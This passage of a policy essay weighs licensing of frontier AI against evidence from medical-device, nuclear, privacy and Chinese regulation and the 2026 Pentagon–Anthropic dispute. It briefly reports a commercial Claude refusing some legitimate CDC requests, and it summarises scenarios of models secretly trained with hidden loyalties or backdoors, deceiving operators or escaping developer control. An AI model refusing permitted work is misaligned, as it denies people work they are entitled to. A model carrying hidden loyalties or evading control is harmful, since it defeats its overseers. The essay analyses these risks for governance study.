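A new type of product may take longer to approve than later versions of it. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, whose makers applied to the FDA between 1977 and 2007. The first device in a product category spent 34% longer under review than the second, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern estimated that a delay of this length could cost a company about 8% of the revenue it expected over the device's life.

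Stern found little support for the idea that the delay occurs because examiners need time to understand a new technology. Some devices that used familiar technology, and counted as new only because the FDA had created another category for a changed design, were delayed too. For example, the FDA first approved the implantable defibrillator, which corrects a dangerous heartbeat, in 1984. When a modified design received its own category in 1997, the first applicant in that category still faced the delay.

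Unclear requirements seem to have mattered more. Stern looked at nine types of device for which the FDA published its evaluation criteria only after it had approved several products. After the criteria were published, review times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Examiners had also gained experience by then, which may account for some of the improvement. For drug-coated stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, the FDA received its first application in 2002 but did not publish criteria until 2008.

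A regulator can also change its requirements. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular thought the FDA was about to approve its device for shrinking enlarged hearts, but the agency recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. Small companies seem to avoid this risk by not entering first. In the heart device industry, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among first entrants than among followers.

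Stern had data only on devices that won approval, so these figures leave out companies that gave up. We also can't tell from them whether the longer reviews made patients safer.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) did examine the safety of medical devices, which the FDA puts in three classes. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence and full approval, which cost companies $75 million on average in one industry survey. For Class II, a company usually has to show its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million and a delay of ten months. Most Class I devices need little more than registration of the factory.

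The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class. Rogers compared the types it moved with similar types it left alone, and checked that innovation in the two groups had followed the same trend before the change.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patents | More than doubled | Up 62%, but not clearly so in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | Up 600% | Up 72% |
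| Price of related medical procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | No consistent change | Fewer hospitalisations |

The 600% increase started from a low base. Before the change, an average of 0.1 new firms a year entered each Class III device type, compared with about 0.7 afterwards. The increase is still strong evidence of foreclosure, because the effect was greatest among firms with the least experience of the FDA. Their submissions of new devices rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced firms.

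More surprisingly, hospitalisations fell by between 61% and 71% after devices moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers attributes this mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s many companies with Class II devices could defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with FDA rules. They lost that defence when the rules no longer applied, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Large companies improved most, which fits Shavell's theory that firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause have less reason to prevent it. When the FDA relaxed rules in 2015 for devices whose makers had already lost this defence, safety did not improve.

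The move from Class III to Class II is more relevant to frontier AI, because it removed the most demanding reviews. Its results are less reassuring. Rogers' preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations, although the overall change in serious harm was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The sample also includes only 12 device types, which the FDA chose because it thought lighter rules could control their risks.

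Rogers estimates that relaxing Class III rules tends to reduce safety when a device type is less than about 30 years old, and to improve it after that. For Class II, the threshold is about 63 years. Before then, companies and regulators may still be discovering how the devices fail.

### When more testing pays

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) provides the best evidence on the other side. It compares the American and European markets for coronary stents from 2004 to 2013. Private organisations approved devices in Europe, much as private verifiers would examine AI models under some of the bills in Congress. The European organisations checked only that a stent was safe, whereas the FDA also required evidence that it worked.

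European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, compared with 11 in the United States, and got the same products ten months earlier. But they knew much less about the stents they were using. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA approved, and the American trials were nearly five times as large.

As the American trials progressed, European doctors used the stents in those trials more, and their use became steadier, which suggests that they were learning from the results. Use of stents outside the trials followed neither pattern. Grennan and Town used a model of the market to weigh better information against higher costs and later access. They concluded that American requirements were about right and that Europe would have gained from trials at least 16 months longer.

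This estimate depends on the model and covers one product whose effects doctors can measure. Both systems already required safety tests, so we also can't infer from it what would happen with no approval at all.

Evidence from stents weakens the case for releasing products first and learning from experience. Doctors in Europe learned almost nothing about a stent's quality from using it, because nobody systematically recorded which patients received which stent and how they fared. Grennan and Town calculate that if monitoring after approval could provide as much information as a trial at no extra cost, patients and companies would gain 15–18%. Iterative governance of AI would also need systematic records of use and outcomes.

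### Nuclear power

Tegmark and Senator Lindsey Graham both offered nuclear power as a model for AI. Critics of licensing use it as a warning because American companies have completed very few reactors in recent decades, though licensing is only part of the reason.

*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose rapidly in the United States but much more slowly in several other countries, and they fell in South Korea. All seven countries licensed their reactors, so a licence requirement alone can't explain the American increase, though the way regulators applied it might.

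Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at American plants in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that. It's hard to separate the effects of safety rules from soft costs completely, since a new rule can also force builders to redo work and pay supervisors for longer.

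Between 2012 and 2018 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved 14 new reactors, but companies have finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The commission reviewed those two for almost four years, and construction then took more than a decade and cost over twice the original estimate. Most of the other licence holders never started building, largely because natural gas was cheap and demand for electricity was growing slowly.

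Licensing was still a heavy burden for companies with new designs. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its application for a small reactor, which the commission certified in January 2023. By then the company planned to sell a more powerful version that needed another approval. Its first customers cancelled their project that November after the expected price of the electricity rose sharply. AI developers replace their products much faster than reactor designers do, so a model could easily be outdated by the time it was approved.

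### Europe's privacy law and the missing apps

Rules can drive companies out of a market even if nobody needs a licence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to answer people's requests about it. Regulators can impose large fines, but the GDPR doesn't require an ordinary app developer to get approval before launch.

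*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. The missing new apps probably mattered more than the ones that disappeared, because developers can't easily predict which of their ideas will succeed. The researchers estimated that GDPR reduced the long-run benefit to users by about a third.

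The study did not put a value on better privacy, so it does not show whether the law was worth having. Apps that the law left untouched are also hard to find, which makes it difficult to rule out other changes in the store as a cause of the fall. But a fall this large casts doubt on the assumption that compulsory audits would avoid the costs of licensing. If an audit costs as much as a licence review, a small developer may give up in either case.

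### China's filing system

China has the largest system of prior approval for AI. Under interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The government calls this a filing, but a company can't legally launch the service without completing it.

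The company first tests its own model. A Chinese standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversive content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The company sends the results and information about its training data to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Provincial officials test the model themselves, then pass the file to the national office for a final decision.

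By the end of 2024 the administration had approved 302 services, or about 18 a month since the rules began. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. These figures exclude companies that failed or gave up. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first attempt for unclear reasons and that the process had taken months. But Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the measures took effect.

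Chinese developers nevertheless produce most of the best open-weight models. One reason is that the measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model and sell it to foreign customers before regulators approve its domestic chatbot. A company that builds its product on an approved model can also use a simpler registration process.

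In their review, officials mostly check what a model says, and a developer can often fix a forbidden answer with a filter or a little more training. They do not require proof that the model could never help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. A review that required such proof would probably take much longer, and a filter on a Chinese website would not be enough to pass it if the developer also published the weights.

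China's success is therefore good evidence that a fast, narrow licence can coexist with a competitive industry. It doesn't prove that the licence is harmless, because Chinese companies might have done even better without it. The licence's main purpose is also political censorship, which anyone who wants to use such a licence in a democracy would have to address.

### India's two-week permission rule

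India's approach was much less organised. In February 2024 a government minister accused Google of breaking Indian law after its chatbot Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms that they needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to offer under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. They also had to label such models as fallible and report back within 15 days.

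The advisory included no definition of "under-tested" and no procedure for applying for permission. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI company Perplexity, called it a bad move by India, and other investors and founders worried that it would cripple start-ups. Lawyers questioned whether the ministry had any power to impose it. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister responsible, said on 4 March that it applied to large platforms, not start-ups, though the text contained no such exception.

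On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. Companies no longer had to get permission or file a report, but they still had to label unreliable models and warn users that the answers might be wrong.

The rule was withdrawn too soon for anyone to measure its effect on innovation. It supports the fear that an official can invent a licence requirement in response to one embarrassing answer. Its withdrawal is also evidence against the view that such rules are always hard to remove. But it was easy to withdraw because it was an informal order that no company had spent money on obeying. A licensing agency with its own staff and budget might be harder to remove.

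### What carries over to frontier AI

The evidence on fixed costs and delay should apply to AI fairly well. Inexperienced firms entered medical device markets much more readily after the FDA relaxed its rules. Like those firms under the stricter rules, an AI start-up would have to raise money for a review and hire people who understood the regulator.

The cost of a delay could be far higher, though. Stern estimated that a device maker loses about 8% of its expected revenue by waiting an extra 7.2 months. If a model's earning power halves every six months, as in the last section's example, the same wait costs its developer 56%. That figure assumes competitors don't have to wait too.

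Frontier developers would also face the first applicant's problem repeatedly, because each new model may have abilities examiners have never seen. Publishing the criteria should help them, as it helped device makers. But the FDA took six years to publish criteria for drug-coated stents, and several generations of AI models would appear in that time. An AI licensing agency would therefore need to write its guidance before it had much experience and revise it often.

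Rogers' results give little support for removing safety reviews for frontier AI models. The devices that became safer under lighter rules were decades old, while the public has had access to general-purpose chatbots for only four years. The results do support exempting models whose abilities and faults have become familiar. They also suggest that liability can replace a review when a company can pay for the damage, which it could not do after a catastrophic accident.

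The lack of adequate tests for AI is a larger obstacle. A trial with 1,300 patients can measure how well a stent does its one job, but examiners have no comparable way to measure whether an AI model will deceive its operators. Grennan and Town's argument for more testing depends on trials that give doctors useful information, so a long but uninformative review of an AI model would impose the delay without the benefit.

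These studies can't measure the value of preventing a catastrophe. A faulty drug or device mainly harms the people who use it, and a regulator can withdraw it before it reaches everyone, which may not be true of a dangerous AI model. Evidence from medicine can therefore improve estimates of the burdens of approval, but it can't show how much licensing frontier AI would be worth.

Kelsey could also wait while people in other countries took thalidomide, and their injuries eventually proved her right. An AI examiner might lack that advantage. If American companies build the most capable models, there may be no earlier users abroad to learn from. If a foreign developer releases such a model first, a disaster might spread beyond the country that allowed the release.

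## The risk that control of AI is abused

An authority that could refuse to license frontier models would have much more power over society than the Food and Drug Administration gained from its power to refuse a sedative, because people use the same models to write software, run businesses, gather intelligence and fight wars. Its officials could approve an ally's model quickly and delay a critic's. They could also reserve the strongest models for the government. With a global shutdown power, one authority could decide who in the world may use them.

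Such abuse would be hard to prove. Tests of frontier models are so inconclusive that an official could nearly always find a safety reason for a political decision. Even if the first people to hold the power use it well, their successors may not.

### Ball's fear of a protected class

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark asked whether "a permanent 1984" would count as doom. Ball's estimate of about 0.01% covered only AI systems taking control and killing large numbers of people. The outcome he feared most was a society like that of the Middle Ages, in which a few people would rule because they controlled "a tool of violence", a middle class would live off its legal privileges, and a large underclass would have very little say over anything. Ball thought this very likely, and substantially more likely under many kinds of regulation, including licensing.

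He did not explain every step, but an earlier remark about banning superintelligence supplies some of the missing reasoning. A ban would have to exempt an approved group of researchers so they could study whether such a system was safe. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel".

This is a serious objection to a ban with an official exemption. It is weaker against a licence that any competent developer can get, because rulers would not have exclusive use of AI that several licensed companies sold to the public. Ball also expected AI to strain the nation-state with or without regulation, so a small group might come to rule even without licensing.

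### An authority that nobody could remove

The worry about world government is much older than AI. Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a single world state would become a "soulless despotism". In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian governments have been vulnerable partly because their subjects and officials could see that other countries were freer and richer. Under a world government, people would have no other country to compare theirs with or flee to.

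Control of AI could make such a government harder to remove. Opponents would need computing power to match its abilities, and the government would decide who got any. It would also have a permanent excuse for surveillance and secrecy, because it would be looking for hidden chips.

The proposals for a world authority are more modest than this. MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, lets member states keep their armies and withdraw on 12 months' notice. But a state that withdraws can resume building dangerous models, so the authority can't guarantee that it will prevent a catastrophe. An authority strong enough to guarantee that may be too strong for its members to remove.

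### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In a 2026 dispute, American officials used discretionary power over one AI developer. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

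On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that did business with the military from doing any with Anthropic. The four-page memo justifying these measures came three days later. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal letter, the memo's author emailed Amodei about a new contract and told him "we are very close here".

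Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the law covers | The risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system | The risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Interim decision | Suspended the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
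| Ruling | For Anthropic on nearly every claim, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, they acted over a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, a later review was enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, and it based this largely on the company's public criticism.

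ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the majority thought its motives irrelevant. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating its design. Nearly every frontier developer trains its models to refuse something, so the government could use the same reasoning against any of them that sells to it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly warned in dissent that officials could now designate any contractor that openly enforced a restriction they disliked.

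On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

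### How much damage the designation did

The undisputed facts are troubling, even though the courts disagree about whether Hegseth was punishing a critic. He announced the penalty before his department had written down its reasons. He also went beyond the law at issue in California, which lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems but doesn't let him ban contractors from all dealings with it.

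More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its government work. The company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Yet the appeals court noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November.

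Anthropic could withstand Hegseth's action partly because his power came from government purchasing, so he could not stop a bank or a hospital from using Claude. An official with licensing power could have done so. A small developer that depended on one government contract might not have survived the 200 days between the lawsuit and the appeals court's ruling.

Officials also wanted Anthropic's best model while they were calling the company a risk. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. Rozenshtein writes that when the Commerce Department suspended Mythos and Fable in June, Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Rozenshtein and Ball both filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington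 case, so neither is a neutral observer.

### Power in private hands

The Pentagon also argued against unaccountable power. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. Lawfare describes the government's fear that undisclosed guardrails enforcing the company's "private view of morality" could endanger soldiers and civilians.

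A good democratic argument against letting AI companies set the rules for how their models are used is that voters can replace a president who wants mass surveillance but not a chief executive whose rules they dislike. Anthropic's future leaders could drop a restriction that the public values or add one that it doesn't. Even well-meant rules can hinder the work of public agencies. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

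Without public control, a few companies would decide who gets the most capable models and on what terms. Anthropic already did this in April when it chose which organisations could use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their software. Tegmark said in the debate that critics such as Senator Bernie Sanders feared that if AI made everyone's work obsolete, people would depend on handouts and power would pass to "a tiny clique in San Francisco".

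*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes a more direct way to take power. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this check. The report identifies three dangers:

- A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that openly obey only that leader.
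- Someone at a developer could secretly train models to serve one person. The models would behave normally until the army or the government depended on them.
- A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

A head of state is best placed to do the first and a company executive the second, while either could do the third. The report therefore treats an unchecked developer and an unchecked government as the same kind of danger. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the report's scenarios are forecasts. They require AI that can replace most of the people a government relies on.

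The report helps explain both sides of the Pentagon dispute. The Pentagon's memo warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", which resembles the report's second danger. The department had no evidence of any, and Anthropic showed that it could not reach or alter a model after delivery. But a developer could still hide something in a model during training, as government lawyers later argued. The report also recommends that developers put rules against helping with a coup into their models and government contracts. Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance serves a similar purpose, yet under the appeals court's reading, training a model to follow such a rule can make a company a supply-chain risk.

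Governments are a more immediate danger than AI companies because they already have police, prisons and armies. Companies have none of these, and the leading ones currently have rivals close behind them. One company could pull far ahead if its models began producing much better successors, and outsiders might not find out in time without a legal right to inspect it. Even people who mainly fear tyranny therefore need some public control, but governments can inspect companies without giving one official the power to decide which models exist.

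### What each safeguard costs

**Published criteria** make favouritism easier to prove. The law in the California case already required Hegseth to consult his officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and explain his decision to Congress. The department's record does not show which milder measures it considered, and the department conceded that it had made procedural errors. These criteria helped Judge Lin overturn the decision almost six months later, but they did not prevent it. A precise list of criteria also leaves out dangers that legislators failed to foresee. A broad word such as "manipulate" covers more of those dangers but restores much of the discretion that the criteria were supposed to remove.

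**Court orders** take time. Judge Lin took 17 days to suspend the Pentagon's measures, which is fast for a court but slow for responding to a cyberattack. If officials need an order first, as under the AEGIS draft, the model stays online while they argue their case. If the court reviews their decision afterwards, the company's model stays offline until the court rules.

Judges may also defer to the government. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same court was less deferential on 4 December, when it stood by a decision striking down an Energy Department emergency order to keep a coal plant open, as Goldberg (2026) reports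 in *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*. An AI authority that presented its decisions as military ones would probably face weaker review.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government "only had to win once" to expose companies that rely on Anthropic's models. A law that lets officials stop models should therefore bar them from using other laws to do so. This would also limit some of what officials can do, since another law might fit an unusual danger better.

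**Time limits** make officials justify an order again. Hegseth's designation had no end date, and he called his decision "final". If it had expired after 30 days, he would have had to produce better evidence to renew it. But if officials miss a deadline, a dangerous model goes back into use. Even a short order can also ruin a launch. A world authority could be limited in the same way by a treaty that expires unless its members renew it. That would make the authority easier to remove, but it would also give states a reason to stockpile chips and prepare to race as the date approached.

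**Shared control among states** would stop any one of them from using a master switch alone. Suppose each state has a 10% chance of supporting an abusive order and a 90% chance of supporting a justified one in time. If they decide independently, the chance of either order passing depends on how many states must agree.

| States that must agree | Chance of an abusive order | Chance of stopping a real danger in time |
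| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 10% | 90% |
| Both of two | 1% | 81% |
| All of three | 0.1% | 73% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97% |

With these invented numbers, a vote of two out of three states is better than a decision by a single state on both counts. But the advantage disappears if the states want to silence the same people, because their decisions are no longer independent. The United States and China would also be reluctant to let a third state outvote them. MIRI's treaty instead requires both to agree, which lets each protect its own laboratories.

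The effect reverses if chips need regular permission to keep running. If both states had to approve each renewal, either could shut down the other's AI industry by withholding consent.

**Independent evaluators** would make it harder to invent a danger. Cloud providers and the Pentagon already tested each new Claude model before the military used it, but the department's record does not discuss why those tests were inadequate. If Hegseth had first needed an outside evaluator to find a fault, he would probably have had no case. But evaluators need time and access to confidential material, and a secret loyalty may be among the hardest dangers to test for. The government could also pressure evaluators who depend on it for clearances or contracts, and developers could pressure those they pay.

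### Whether many centres are safer than one

Polycentric governance gave Anthropic some protection. The California court struck down the ban on contractors' dealings with the company, although the designation under the other law stayed in force. Private customers could ignore the Pentagon's opinion, and the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar civilian agencies from using Claude.

But several authorities that looked independent followed the president's lead. Federal agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's post. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it the next day, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove it, though Congress set up both as independent commissions. By the Ostroms' test, a body that changes its policy when the president posts a message is not a separate centre of decision-making, at least on that issue. Independence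 requires protections that a president can't easily remove, such as life tenure for judges, separate voters for state governments, and other customers for companies.

Adding centres of control can also create more opportunities for abuse. If ten authorities can each stop a model, a developer has to stay on good terms with all ten. A safer arrangement lets many authorities inspect models but makes stopping a model harder, for example by requiring an official and a court to agree. Several inspectors can compare their findings, and one can reveal a danger that another has ignored or show that another has invented one.

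Decentralised governance can't prevent a government from using AI to oppress its own people. But it leaves other countries independent, so critics can work there and developers can build different systems, which makes the oppression less likely to become permanent. That independence would also let a reckless developer move abroad to avoid regulation. How much of that risk to accept depends on whether a catastrophe seems more likely to come from an uncontrolled model or from a government that can't be removed, and there is no reliable estimate of either probability.
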